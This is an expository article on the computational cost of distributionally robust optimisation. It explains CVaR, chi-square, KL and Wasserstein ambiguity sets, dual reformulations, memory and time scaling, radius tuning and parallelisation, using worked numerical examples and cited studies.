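# The Computational Cost of Distributionally Robust Training, and What Efficient Approximations Preserve

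## What distributionally robust training asks for and what it guarantees

Distributionally robust training is a way to fit a model, or choose a decision, when the data may misrepresent the conditions in which the model or decision will be used. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the observed data. Robust training defines a set of candidate distributions around the data and minimises the highest expected loss across that set. Most of the literature uses the name distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO.

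The idea comes from operations research. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to a 1958 study in which Herbert Scarf asked how much stock a seller should order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Machine learning researchers adopted the approach much later and with far larger data sets, for which the computation needed to find the worst distribution becomes a problem in itself.

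### Ordinary training and where it fails

Take N data points zᵢ, each a vector of m numbers, such as a patient's measurements and diagnosis. A decision x is a vector of d numbers: the parameters of a model, say, or the amounts of stock to order. The loss ℓ(x, z) measures how badly x does on z. Ordinary training solves

minimise over x: (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(x, zᵢ)

Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation, and operations researchers call it sample average approximation. People would like to minimise the expected loss under the distribution that generated the data, but they cannot observe that distribution, so they solve this problem instead.

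With enough data from the right source, the substitute works well. On small samples, it tends to underestimate the loss of the decision that training selects. Suppose twenty decisions are equally good. Their average losses on a small sample will differ by chance, and ordinary training will pick the decision with the lowest average, so the loss it reports is too low. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and machine learning researchers call it overfitting. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that it occurs even when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

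Distribution shift is a separate problem, and more data from the original source will not fix it. A classifier with a low average loss may do badly on a group that makes up 5% of the training data. If that group makes up half the users after deployment, average training loss was the wrong objective. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) addresses this concern and aims for models that perform reliably across subpopulations and environments.

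### The min-max problem

Distributionally robust training replaces the average with a maximum:

minimise over x: max over Q in 𝒰 of E_Q[ℓ(x, z)]

Here 𝒰 is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions under which the decision x must perform well. Q is one distribution in it, and E_Q[ℓ(x, z)] is the expected loss of x when the data follow Q. The inner problem maximises this loss over 𝒰, as if an adversary saw x and then picked the most damaging Q. Its value is the robust risk of x. Strictly, this value is a supremum, since for some losses no single worst distribution exists. The outer minimisation chooses the x with the smallest robust risk.

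A radius ρ controls the size of most ambiguity sets. At ρ = 0, the set contains only the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/N on each data point, so the problem reduces to ordinary training. As ρ grows, the adversary can choose from more distributions, so the robust risk of every decision rises or stays the same.

Choosing 𝒰 is nearly all of the modelling. The set should be large enough to contain the true distribution and small enough to exclude implausible ones. Scarf's set, which contains all distributions with a given mean and variance, does poorly at excluding implausible ones, because very different distributions can share a mean and variance, and collecting more data does not remove them. Later work mostly uses neighbourhoods of the empirical distribution, which can shrink as data accumulate. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives two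 canonical examples, φ-divergence sets and Wasserstein sets. The adversary reweights the data points in the common φ-divergence sets and moves them in a Wasserstein set.

### Reweighting sets

In a reweighting set, the adversary gives each data point i a non-negative weight qᵢ, and the weights sum to one. The robust risk is the largest value of Σᵢ qᵢℓᵢ over the weights the set allows, where ℓᵢ = ℓ(x, zᵢ). Reweighting sets differ in how they limit the weights.

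The simplest limit is a cap on each of them:

qᵢ ≤ 1/(αN) for every i

The adversary maximizes the weighted average loss by giving the largest losses the most weight the cap allows until it has assigned all the weight. That maximum is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, which is the average of the worst fraction α of the losses.

Suppose a decision has losses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 on five data points, for an average of 4. At α = 40% the cap is 1/(0.4 × 5) = 1/2, so the adversary puts half the weight on 10 and half on 4, and CVaR is 7. At α = 20% the cap is 1, and CVaR is the largest loss, 10. At α = 100% every weight must equal 1/5, so CVaR equals the average. A second decision with losses 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5 has an average of 4.6 and a CVaR of 5 at α = 40%. Ordinary training therefore selects the first decision, while training on CVaR at α = 40% selects the second.

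The chi-square ball limits the total departure from equal weights instead of capping each one. In the form that Levy and colleagues use, the condition is

(1/(2N)) Σᵢ (N qᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ

Kuhn and colleagues define the divergence without the factor ½, so a radius of 0.5 here is a radius of 1 in their convention. As long as no weight reaches zero, the robust risk equals the average loss plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the losses. For the five losses above, the standard deviation is √10, so at ρ = 0.5 the robust risk is 4 + √10, or about 7.16. This is close to the CVaR figure, but all five losses still count, with weights from about 0.01 on the smallest to 0.58 on the largest, whereas CVaR at level 40% ignores three of them.

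A third common choice, the KL set, caps the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σᵢ qᵢ log(N qᵢ) at ρ. Its worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ) for some λ > 0, so weight rises smoothly and steeply with loss.

Solving a maximisation inside a minimisation is awkward, and duality often removes the need. It replaces the adversary's maximum with a minimum over one or two extra numbers, the multipliers. For CVaR, the dual form is

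CVaR = min over η of [ η + (1/(αN)) Σᵢ max(ℓᵢ − η, 0) ]

The multiplier η acts as a threshold, and each loss contributes only the amount by which it exceeds η. In the example, η = 4 leaves only the excess of 6 from the largest loss, which gives 4 + 6/2 = 7. Setting η = 3 also gives 7, while η = 2 or η = 5 gives 7.5. In general, a badly chosen threshold can only overstate CVaR, and the best threshold lies where the worst fraction α of the ranked losses begins. The trainer can therefore minimise over x and η together, and ordinary stochastic gradient methods can handle the problem because the objective is now an average over data points.

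The KL set has a dual in the same spirit:

min over λ > 0 of [ λρ + λ log( (1/N) Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/λ) ) ]

A large λ keeps the weights nearly equal, and a small one concentrates them on the worst points.

### Transport sets

A transport set lets the adversary move data points, at a cost. The standard case is the Wasserstein ball. Picture the empirical distribution as N equal piles of sand and Q as a different arrangement of the same sand. The Wasserstein distance W(Q, P̂) between Q and the empirical distribution P̂ is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one into the other:

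W(Q, P̂) = min over transport plans of E‖z − ẑ‖

where ẑ is where a grain starts and z is where it ends up. The ambiguity set holds every Q with W(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ. The radius therefore has the units of the data. With five points and ρ = 0.5, the adversary may shift every point by 0.5, or shift one point by 2.5 and leave the others alone, or split a pile and send its parts to different places.

The dual form of the robust risk is

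min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λρ + (1/N) Σᵢ max over z of ( ℓ(x, z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖ ) ]

Here the multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of distance. For each data point, the adversary picks the location z that maximises the increase in loss minus λ times the distance moved. Points move far when λ is small and stay where they are when it is large. The outer minimisation finds the λ at which the total distance moved fits the budget ρ.

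For example, suppose the data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss equals the data value. If the penalty λ per unit of movement is below 1, moving a point upwards always raises the loss by more than the penalty, so the inner maximum is infinite. If λ is at least 1, no move increases the loss by more than the penalty, so the dual value is 0.5λ + 4. This is smallest at λ = 1, which gives a robust risk of 4.5. The average loss without any shift is 4, and an average upward shift of 0.5 raises it by 0.5.

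Kuhn and colleagues prove that this dual equals the robust risk whenever the radius is positive and the loss satisfies mild regularity conditions. Even without the equality, every λ gives an upper bound on the robust risk, provided the search over z finds the true maximum. For each data point, this search is an optimisation problem in m dimensions, and its difficulty depends on the shape of the loss. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that when the loss is the largest of K concave functions of the data, the whole problem reduces to a finite convex program, and in some useful cases to a linear one. They conclude that the robust problem is not significantly harder than ordinary training. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) argues that Wasserstein problems are difficult to solve tractably, because such reformulations assume a convexity that deep learning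 rarely offers. The disagreement is mostly about which losses are being considered, since the theorem covers a piecewise linear inventory cost but generally not a neural network's loss.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* also describes a limitation of the easier family. A KL or chi-square adversary can only reweight examples already in the data. If the training set contains no photographs taken at night, no reweighting will produce one. A transport adversary can put weight on points that nobody has observed, including some that could never occur.

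### Two guarantees

People often speak of "the" robustness guarantee, but there are two, and they rest on different things.

By definition, if the robust risk of x is R, then the expected loss of x is at most R under every distribution in the ambiguity set. This worst-case guarantee is deterministic. For CVaR, it means that any group making up at least a fraction α of the data has an average loss of at most R. In the five-point example, no two points have an average loss above 7. This is the guarantee that matters for shifted data, but it applies only if the ambiguity set contains the distribution after deployment. Judging whether that distribution lies within ρ of the training data requires information beyond the training data.

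The statistical guarantee is that, if the radius is large enough for the ambiguity set to contain the true data distribution with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the sample, then the robust risk is an upper bound on the true expected loss with at least that probability. The bound holds whenever the set contains the true distribution, because the robust risk is the maximum expected loss over all distributions in the set.

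As Kuhn and colleagues state the theorem, the bound holds for all decisions at once, including decisions that do not minimise anything. This is important for approximate methods, because a decision found by such a method still has a valid bound, namely its own robust risk. However, that robust risk may be higher than necessary, and the user may have no reliable figure for it.

How large must the radius be? For Wasserstein balls there is an explicit answer, provided the true distribution has light tails and the N points are independent draws from it. Once N is large enough, and outside the special case m = 2, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give

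ρ = ( log(c₁/β) / (c₂N) )^(1/max(m, 2))

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the tails and the dimension. The exponent is the bad news. In m dimensions, with m above 2, halving the radius takes 2^m times as much data, which for ten dimensions is a factor of 1,024. Kuhn and colleagues report that this rate is essentially the best possible for a ball that must contain the true distribution, though for linear prediction models other arguments recover a radius of order 1/√N whatever the dimension. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves warn against using the formula as it stands. The ball it produces is larger than necessary, and the robust risk can remain a valid bound even when the true distribution lies outside the ball. They recommend setting the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping instead, which gives up the formal promise.

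The containment argument fails for reweighting sets when the data are continuous. Every distribution in a KL ball around the sample puts all its weight on the N observed points, where a continuous distribution puts none, so a ball of any radius contains the true distribution with probability zero. The same holds for CVaR and chi-square sets built on the sample. These sets can still offer statistical protection, because containment is sufficient for the bound but not necessary. For the chi-square ball, Kuhn and colleagues describe finite-sample bounds that combine a concentration inequality for the average loss with a measure of how rich the class of losses is. The error in these bounds shrinks at the rate 1/√N, but unlike a containment bound, they depend on the complexity of the model.

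Kuhn and colleagues summarise work by Jose Blanchet and Alexander Shapiro on what happens when the radius shrinks as the sample size N grows. For Wasserstein balls whose radius falls faster than 1/√N, the effect of robustness becomes negligible next to ordinary sampling error, and the solution behaves like that of ordinary training. The extra computation would therefore bring little benefit to someone who has a very large sample, isn't worried about shift and uses a rapidly shrinking radius.

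### What counts as exact, and what it costs

An exact solution minimises the stated robust risk, up to solver tolerance, without changing the ambiguity set or the objective. Reformulating the problem through its dual preserves exactness when the primal and dual optimal values are equal. The convex program of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn is exact when the loss is a maximum of concave functions. Otherwise, it still gives an upper bound on the robust risk, but its minimiser may differ from the true one.

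That upper bound is an example of a certificate, a computed number that is provably at least the robust risk of the chosen decision. In the CVaR example, the threshold η = 5 gave 7.5, a valid but slightly loose certificate for the robust risk of 7. (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the word for a bound on the true expected loss. If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with probability 1 − β, a certificate in our sense is also one in theirs with that probability.) A surrogate is an objective that a method minimises in place of the robust risk because it takes less computation, and it need not bound anything. In an extreme case, a method computes CVaR separately on random batches of one data point each and averages the results. A batch with a single loss has nothing to reweight, so the result is the ordinary average of 4, far below the robust risk of 7.

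Four costs decide whether an exact solution is affordable, and they can point in different directions.

The usual unit of work for stochastic methods is the gradient evaluation, one computation of the loss gradient at one data point. Levy and colleagues count how many evaluations a method needs before its expected robust risk is within ε of the minimum. For convex losses, ordinary training by stochastic subgradient steps needs on the order of 1/ε² evaluations, regardless of the number of data points or parameters. An exact robust step needs all N losses before the adversary can choose the weights, so the work per step grows with N. To convert the count into running time, Levy and colleagues multiply it by d plus the time for one loss and gradient. The adversary adds little computation in their setting, since finding the weights for a batch of n losses takes time of order n log n, roughly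 that of sorting them. For transport methods, the conversion understates the running time unless it includes the search over z, which may take many gradient evaluations at every data point.

Memory is the largest amount of data and working variables a method must hold at once. A method that is fast in theory can still be impractical if it needs too much memory. General-purpose solvers typically use second-order interior-point methods. These reach high accuracy, but Kuhn and colleagues caution that they may not scale to large problems.

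Elapsed time, or how long the user waits, depends on the hardware as well as the algorithm. The fourth measure, the number of steps that must run one after another, limits how short it can be. Suppose a method takes 1,000 steps and evaluates a million gradients at each. A thousand processors can split the evaluations within each step, which greatly shortens the wait but leaves the total at a billion evaluations. Step 500 still can't start until step 499 finishes, because it uses the result of step 499.

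## Counting the cost of an exact solution

You can work out most of the computation an exact solution needs before running anything, using the number of data points N, the dimension m of the data, the number K of pieces in the loss and the type of ambiguity set. One robust problem with 500 data points may be barely larger than ordinary training, while another with 15 may not fit on an ordinary computer.

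### The size of a transport problem

With a transport set, the adversary's problem has infinitely many variables because, as Kuhn and colleagues explain, that is how many it takes to describe an arbitrary distribution. Duality leaves finitely many variables but infinitely many constraints, because the dual bound must hold at every location z to which the adversary could move a data point. Before 2015, the leading methods handled Wasserstein problems by global optimisation, which, according to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, quickly became far too slow. Their reformulation removes the infinitely many constraints when the loss is the largest of K concave pieces ℓₖ(x, z).

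Take the dual from the previous section and write sᵢ for the result of the search over z at data point i. For every piece k and every location z, sᵢ must satisfy

ℓₖ(x, z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖ ≤ sᵢ

The distance is the awkward term. Suppose we charge the adversary w·(z − zᵢ) for a move instead, where w is a vector of m numbers with length at most λ. (For Euclidean distance this is ordinary length. Other distances need the matching dual norm.) This linear charge never exceeds the true one, so using it can only overstate the maximum. And because ℓₖ is concave, some choice of w gives exactly the right maximum. The solver can therefore search for that w along with everything else:

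minimise over x, λ, s and w: λρ + (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ

subject to, for every i and k: max over z of [ ℓₖ(x, z) − wᵢₖ·(z − zᵢ) ] ≤ sᵢ and ‖wᵢₖ‖ ≤ λ

For affine and quadratic pieces, algebra or linear programming duality removes the remaining maximum over z and leaves a finite convex program, but this program needs a separate vector wᵢₖ for every pair of data point and piece.

The vectors wᵢₖ drop out of the problem when each piece is affine, aₖ·z + bₖ, and the data can lie anywhere. The penalty must then cancel the slope of the piece exactly, because otherwise the adversary could gain without limit by moving far enough. So wᵢₖ equals aₖ for every data point, and the solver doesn't have to find it. Robustness therefore adds only the variable λ and K limits on the slopes to the NK inequalities that ordinary training would need for the same loss.

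The extra variables return when the data are restricted. If demand cannot be negative or exceed some maximum, the adversary cannot move points outside that range, and the solver needs a multiplier for each restriction, for every pair of data point and piece. A box in m dimensions has 2m restrictions. With concave quadratic pieces, the solver needs all NK vectors wᵢₖ even when the data are unrestricted. The table gives approximate counts, with an example for N = 500, K = 3 and m = 500.

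| Loss and data range | Variables besides x | Norm limits and other cones | Variables in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine pieces, unrestricted data | N | K | 501 |
| Affine pieces, data in a box | 2NKm | NK | 1.5 million |
| Concave quadratic pieces, unrestricted data | NKm | 2NK | 750,000 |

A cone here is a constraint that a vector's length is at most some number. With some distances, such as the sum of the changes in each coordinate, the norm limits become linear inequalities. If the pieces are also affine, the problem can be a linear program, which solvers handle more easily.

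### Memory

The number of variables understates the memory a solver needs, because the solver also stores the coefficients that connect them. A quadratic piece has an m × m matrix describing its curvature, and the standard form writes out this matrix again for every data point. That makes NK blocks of m² numbers each. In the example,

N × K × m² = 500 × 3 × 500² = 375 million numbers

At 8 bytes per number, one copy takes 3 GB. A solver needs more because it also stores working variables and the factors of the linear systems it solves.

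Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, tried a problem of exactly this size on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The commercial solvers MOSEK and Gurobi only had to compute the robust risk of a fixed decision x, which involves no training. MOSEK ran out of memory, and Gurobi had not finished after ten minutes.

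Both solvers also failed with N = 100 and m = 1,000. That problem has a fifth of the data points, but its blocks hold nearly as many numbers (300 million). With N = 10, m = 500 and up to ten pieces, the blocks hold at most 25 million numbers, and MOSEK took about as long as the specialised algorithm that Chen and colleagues proposed. The product NKm² predicts these outcomes much better than N does.

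Most of the 3 GB is repeated data, because the standard form stores 500 copies of each curvature matrix. The example has only three different matrices, which together take 6 MB. If the matrices were diagonal, each block would have only m non-zero entries, and the total would fall to 750,000 numbers. So when a count is too high, another way of writing the same problem may still be small enough to solve.

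### Why time can grow faster than size

Interior-point methods approach the solution through the inside of the feasible region. They usually need only a few dozen iterations, and this number rises slowly with the size of the problem. But each iteration takes a lot of computation, because the solver must solve a system of linear equations to find its next step.

If every equation involves every unknown, solving a system takes time proportional to the cube of its size, so ten times as many unknowns means a thousand times as much work. Treated as such a system, the quadratic example would need around 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per iteration and 4.5 terabytes to store the matrix alone, which is impractical.

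The system is mostly zeros because the vectors wᵢₖ for different pairs never appear in the same constraint. Only x, λ, the sᵢ and a few other shared variables connect them. A solver that takes advantage of this can eliminate the vectors one at a time. Each elimination takes on the order of m³ operations, provided that d, the dimension of the decision, is no larger than m. The total is then on the order of NKm³ per iteration, or about 2 × 10¹¹ in the example. A laptop with enough memory can perform that many operations.

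In this favourable case, time is linear in N and cubic in m. Doubling the number of data points doubles the variables, the memory and the time, while doubling the dimension doubles the variables, quadruples the memory and multiplies the time by eight. In less favourable cases, the solver eliminates variables in an order that replaces zeros with nonzero numbers, and time then grows faster than linearly in N. A given solver's running time is hard to predict from the formulas, so timing a few small versions of the problem is usually a better guide.

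### A case of mild growth

In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization for Real-Time Economic Dispatch*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) planned the output of generators and batteries on a standard test grid with 118 connection points. The uncertain quantities described the signals sent to generators to correct small imbalances between supply and demand. On a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory, the solver MOSEK took 1.46 seconds with 30 samples, 2.36 with 60, 3.12 with 90 and 4.76 with 120.

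Four times the data therefore took 3.3 times as long, and the table above shows why. The pieces were affine and Liu and colleagues assumed no bounds on the uncertain quantities, so their problem falls in the row that requires the least computation. Four timings are too few to show how the growth would continue, though. The last 30 samples added 1.64 seconds, about twice as much as the 30 before them. Going from 30 to 120 samples reduced the total cost of running the grid by only about 0.05%.

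This solution may not be exact for the original problem, because the reported timings are for minimising an upper bound on the worst-case cost. The grid had 19 generators, and the cost of each was the largest of three affine functions. The sum of these costs is also a maximum of affine functions, but it has one piece for every way of choosing a function for each generator, or 3¹⁹ pieces (more than a billion). Liu and colleagues avoided this by giving each generator its own adversary, which could choose its own worst distribution. This reduced the number of pieces for generation costs to 19 × 3 = 57. Separate adversaries can do at least as much damage as a single one, so the new objective is never lower than the original worst-case cost.

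### When the dimension is the problem

The same exponential growth occurs in the newsvendor problem, a classic inventory problem. A seller orders stock before knowing demand, then pays a holding cost for each unsold unit and a shortage cost for each unit of unmet demand. For one item, the loss is the larger of two affine functions of demand. For 20 items, the total loss has a separate affine piece for each combination of surpluses and shortages, so K = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

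With only 15 data points, this makes 15.7 million pairs of a data point and a piece. If demand lies in a box, each pair needs 40 multipliers, for a total of 629 million variables. *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Meng, Cory-Wright and Wiesemann, 2026) reports that the exact reformulation exhausted 64 GB of memory at this size. Using less data would hardly have helped, since even a single data point would need 42 million variables. Dropping five items would divide the number of pieces by 32.

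Part of the difficulty is that Meng and colleagues use Euclidean distance, under which the effect of changing one item's demand depends on the changes to all the others. If the distance were the sum of the absolute changes, the search over z would split into 20 separate searches, one for each item. Each item would then need only two pieces, for a total of 40 per data point instead of a million. But this would change the ambiguity set, so someone with a good reason to use Euclidean distance would be solving the wrong problem.

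Other losses have no finite list of pieces. One example, from Meng and colleagues, is the sum of squared waiting times in an appointment schedule. This loss is convex in the uncertain service times, but it is a maximum of infinitely many affine functions. The search over z then maximizes a convex function minus a distance penalty that is also convex.

A search can find the highest point of a concave function by climbing from any starting point, because every upward step leads towards the top. Maximizing a convex function over a box is harder. The maximum lies at a corner, but a box in m dimensions has 2^m corners, and a search that climbs from one starting point may stop at the wrong one. The distance penalty complicates the problem further. Meng and colleagues point out that such problems are NP-hard in general, even for highly structured quadratic functions, so no algorithm can solve every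 case in time polynomial in the size of the problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Just computing the robust risk of a fixed decision takes one such search for each data point, and a solver that stops too early on any of them may return a value that is too low. Some finite convex problems give a safe upper bound instead, but Meng and colleagues note that the size of these problems typically grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

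"In general" matters here, because some convex losses are easy. Suppose the loss is L(z·x), where L is convex and its slope never exceeds some number, and suppose the data can lie anywhere. With Euclidean distance, the robust risk is then

(1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ·x) + ρ Lip(L) ‖x‖

where Lip(L) is the steepest slope of L. This is ordinary training with a penalty on the size of x, and it takes about as long. Restricting the data to a box, which sounds like a simplification, removes this shortcut. If the loss is quadratic in z, leaving the data unrestricted doesn't help either, because the loss rises faster than the cost of moving and the robust risk can be infinite.

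### The full-batch cost of a reweighting set

Reweighting sets don't need this machinery because the adversary only chooses N weights and doesn't search for new locations. A general-purpose solver can still handle the whole problem when it is small. For CVaR, the dual form adds only N + 1 variables regardless of the dimension. These are the threshold η and, for each data point, a variable for the excess over η.

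Larger problems call for a method that takes many cheap steps. The simplest is the full-batch subgradient method, which repeats the following:

1. Compute the loss and its gradient at all N data points.
2. Find the worst-case weights qᵢ for these losses.
3. Average the gradients using those weights, and move x a short distance in the opposite direction.

The weighted average in the last step is a valid downhill guide for the robust risk, because a small change in x affects the robust risk mainly through the losses and only slightly through the change in the weights. (Where several sets of weights tie for worst, the average is a subgradient, and the method still converges.) Since the weights sum to one, the average is also no longer than the longest of the individual gradients. The robust risk is therefore no steeper than the loss itself, and the method needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to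 come within ε of the minimum, just as it would in ordinary training. As Levy and colleagues show, this gives a total of order

N/ε² gradient evaluations

for any reweighting set, when the loss is convex and has a bounded slope.

With a million data points and ε = 0.01, the method takes 10,000 steps and evaluates 10 billion gradients. Ordinary training with one random data point per step would evaluate 10,000. Aiming for ε = 0.001 multiplies both gradient counts by 100. These estimates ignore the constants, which depend on the steepness of the loss and the range of x.

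Full-batch CVaR training can skip some of this work because data points with zero weight contribute nothing to the average, and most weights are zero when α is small. At α = 1%, it needs gradients for only the worst 1% of the data. Finding those points still requires computing all N losses, so the cost remains proportional to N.

Dimension matters much less here than in transport problems. The number of evaluations doesn't depend on m or d, although each evaluation takes longer when the model is larger. Memory is rarely an obstacle, because the method can read the data in portions and keep only one loss and one weight for each point, which takes 16 MB for a million points. Time is much more likely than memory to limit a full-batch method. For several of these sets, there are stochastic methods that need an amount of computation independent of N, so the full-batch figure is best read as the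 computation needed by the most straightforward approach.

### Paying again to choose the radius

All these estimates are for a single radius, but the cross-validation that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend for choosing it has to try many. With five folds, the user splits the data into five parts, trains on four of them and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test set. Every candidate radius has to go through the whole procedure, so the number of solves is

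number of folds × number of radii

Meng and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to choose among 30 positive radii and a radius of zero. The zero radius needs only ordinary training, which leaves 150 robust problems, plus one more to train on all the data with the chosen radius. If each robust problem takes ten minutes to solve, the whole procedure takes about 25 hours.

In the power grid problem, one solve takes only 3.12 seconds, but the 150 solves needed to choose the radius take nearly eight minutes. Grid operators typically plan again every five minutes, so they would have to choose the radius ahead of time and reuse it.

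A second parameter multiplies the number of solves again. Meng and colleagues tried 308 combinations in one experiment with a smoothed, two-parameter version of the Wasserstein set, which makes 1,540 solves with five folds. An approximation that speeds up each solve but adds a parameter may be slower overall, so a fair comparison should include the tuning.

Cross-validation doesn't change how computation grows with N. Each fold trains on a fixed share of the data, 80% with five folds, so if doubling N doubles the computation without tuning, it also does so with tuning. But cross-validation multiplies the running time, in this case by 150, so the computation becomes unacceptable at a smaller N.

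### Does the cost grow steeply with sample size?

For a fixed loss, dimension and accuracy, every count so far is proportional to N: the variables and memory in the transport reformulation, the gradient evaluations in the full-batch method, and the NP-hard searches, of which there is one per data point. For losses made of concave pieces, Chen and colleagues also give an exact solver for the inner problem whose running time is linear in N, up to logarithmic factors. These problems therefore do not inherently require computation that grows steeply with N.

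Steep growth can still appear in practice, most simply when the solver handles the linear systems badly and time grows faster than the number of variables. Running out of memory can also look like steep growth. Memory use rises in proportion to N, but the computer has a fixed amount, so solving times may increase gently until the next size fails altogether.

Larger data sets also tend to have more measurements per data point. If N and m both double, the quadratic reformulation needs eight times as much memory and, even in the favourable case, takes 16 times as long to solve. Someone who plots memory or time against the number of data points will see a steep curve and may attribute it to the sample size, although the increase in dimension causes most of it.

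Accuracy has a similar effect on reweighting sets. The sampling error in an average loss shrinks like 1/√N, so a user with more data may want a more precise solution and set ε in proportion to 1/√N. The number of gradient evaluations in full-batch training, which scales as N/ε², then grows like N², so four times as much data takes 16 times as many evaluations. Ordinary stochastic training under the same rule needs only four times as many. Keeping ε fixed avoids the quadratic growth. This may be reasonable when the main worry is distribution shift, because a more precise solution on the training data doesn't make the ambiguity set describe future conditions any better.

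## What can and cannot run in parallel

In ordinary training, ten computers that each hold a tenth of the data can finish in about a tenth of the time. Each computer adds up its own losses or gradients, and one final addition combines the ten totals. The exact computation for robust training also grows in proportion to the number of data points N, but splitting it takes more coordination, because the adversary's best choice for one data point depends on all the others.

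### Why local robust risks don't add up

Suppose one worker (a processor or a computer) holds the losses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another holds 5, 6, 7 and 8. The average of all eight is 4.5, and so is the mean of the workers' own averages, 2.5 and 6.5. CVaR at level 25% is the average of the largest two losses, which is 7.5. But if each worker computes CVaR on its own four losses, the results are 4 and 8, and their mean is only 6, because the first worker puts all its weight on the loss of 4, while the adversary would put that weight on the 7.

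When the workers hold equal numbers of data points, the mean of their local values can never be too high. Joining their local weights gives a set of weights that the global cap also allows, so the true maximum is at least as large. The error is therefore always in the unsafe direction. (A single computer that averages CVaR over small batches makes the same error, which the next section covers.)

The workers can fix this by agreeing on the threshold η in the dual form of CVaR. At η = 6, the first worker returns a total excess of 0 and the second returns 1 + 2 = 3, which gives 6 + 3/2 = 7.5. Finding η takes very little communication. A coordinator sends out a value, each worker returns the number of its losses above it, and the coordinator adjusts the value until the total count is two. The search starts at 4.5, halfway between the smallest and largest losses, and finds four losses above it.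 The next value is 6.25, halfway between 4.5 and 8, which has two losses above it. A million losses would take around twenty rounds.

The trainer can avoid even those rounds by treating η as another variable and optimizing it together with x. Each step then sends only one more number than ordinary training would, but η is slightly wrong until training converges.

With a transport set, the workers share a budget instead of a threshold. Suppose a budget of b lets the adversary raise the loss by 2√b at one data point and by 4√b at another, and the radius allows an average budget of 2.5 per point. Giving each point 2.5 raises the average loss by about 4.74. Giving 1 to the first and 4 to the second raises it by 5, so two workers that each held one point and used an equal share of the budget would understate the robust risk.

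Here the workers need a common multiplier λ, which sets the penalty for using budget. Once λ is fixed, each data point's problem is independent of the others. At λ = 2, the best budgets for the two points are 0.25 and 1, which average 0.625, well below the allowed average of 2.5. At λ = 0.5, they are 4 and 16, which average 10 and far exceed the limit. At λ = 1, they are 1 and 4, which average exactly 2.5.

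*Robust Distributed Learning Against Both Distributional Shifts and Byzantine Attacks* (2022) avoids the search for λ by fixing its value in advance. The objective then becomes a plain average over data points, which can be split directly across workers. But the user no longer chooses the radius, so this gives up an exact solution of the original problem.

### Interior-point steps

The shared threshold or budget is therefore a small obstacle, but a general-purpose solver has a more serious one. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *D-PDLP* that interior-point methods rely on a sequence of matrix factorisations, which are difficult to split across processors. Each iteration starts where the previous one ended, so the few dozen iterations must run one after another. Within an iteration, the solver eliminates unknowns from a large system of equations, and eliminating one changes the equations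 for the unknowns linked to it.

How much of this work must run in sequence depends on which variables are linked, and in transport problems few of them are. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn pointed out in 2015 that only a single norm constraint linked the variables for different sample points in one of their convex programs. They predicted, but did not measure, a substantial speed-up from decomposition on large data sets.

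A rough count supports them. The quadratic example in the previous section had 500 data points, three pieces and 500 dimensions, so the solver must eliminate NK = 1,500 vectors, which different processors can do at the same time. They then add up their results and solve one shared system for x and λ, which takes about as long as a single elimination if x also has 500 dimensions. If each elimination takes one unit of time, one processor needs 1,501 units per iteration. With 150 processors, each handles ten vectors before the shared step, so an iteration takes 11 units and is about 136 times faster. With 1,500 processors it takes 2 units, and adding more helps only if they can also split the shared system. Memory can be split in the same way, because each computer has to store only the blocks for its own data points.

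This estimate ignores communication and assumes that the software detects the structure, which a general-purpose solver may not do. A standard package may therefore run far less of the work in parallel than the mathematics allows.

### How many updates must happen in sequence

The updates to x are harder to run in parallel because each one depends on the previous result. Could a better method use the extra processors to try many values of x at once and finish in fewer steps?

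Theorists have studied this question by counting rounds. In each round, an algorithm may compute gradients at many points simultaneously, but it must wait for all of them before choosing the next points. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) traces the work to Arkadi Nemirovski, who proved that the number of rounds must grow roughly as d^(1/3) when x lies in a box. For x in a ball, Balkanski and Singer proved in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) that no algorithm using fewer than about d^(1/3) rounds can converge faster than one that computes a single gradient per round. This holds even if the number of gradients per round is any polynomial in d.

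Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, raised the limit to about √d rounds. Plain gradient descent is the best possible method up to that point. Beyond it, parallel queries help, and the paper describes a faster method for that range.

The effect depends heavily on the size of the model. Gradient descent comes within about 1/√t of the minimum after t steps, ignoring constants. A model with d = 1,000,000 parameters has √d = 1,000, so in the worst case no method gets within about 0.03 of the minimum in far fewer than 1,000 rounds. With 500 parameters, √d is about 22, and the result hardly limits how quickly a method can reach a useful accuracy.

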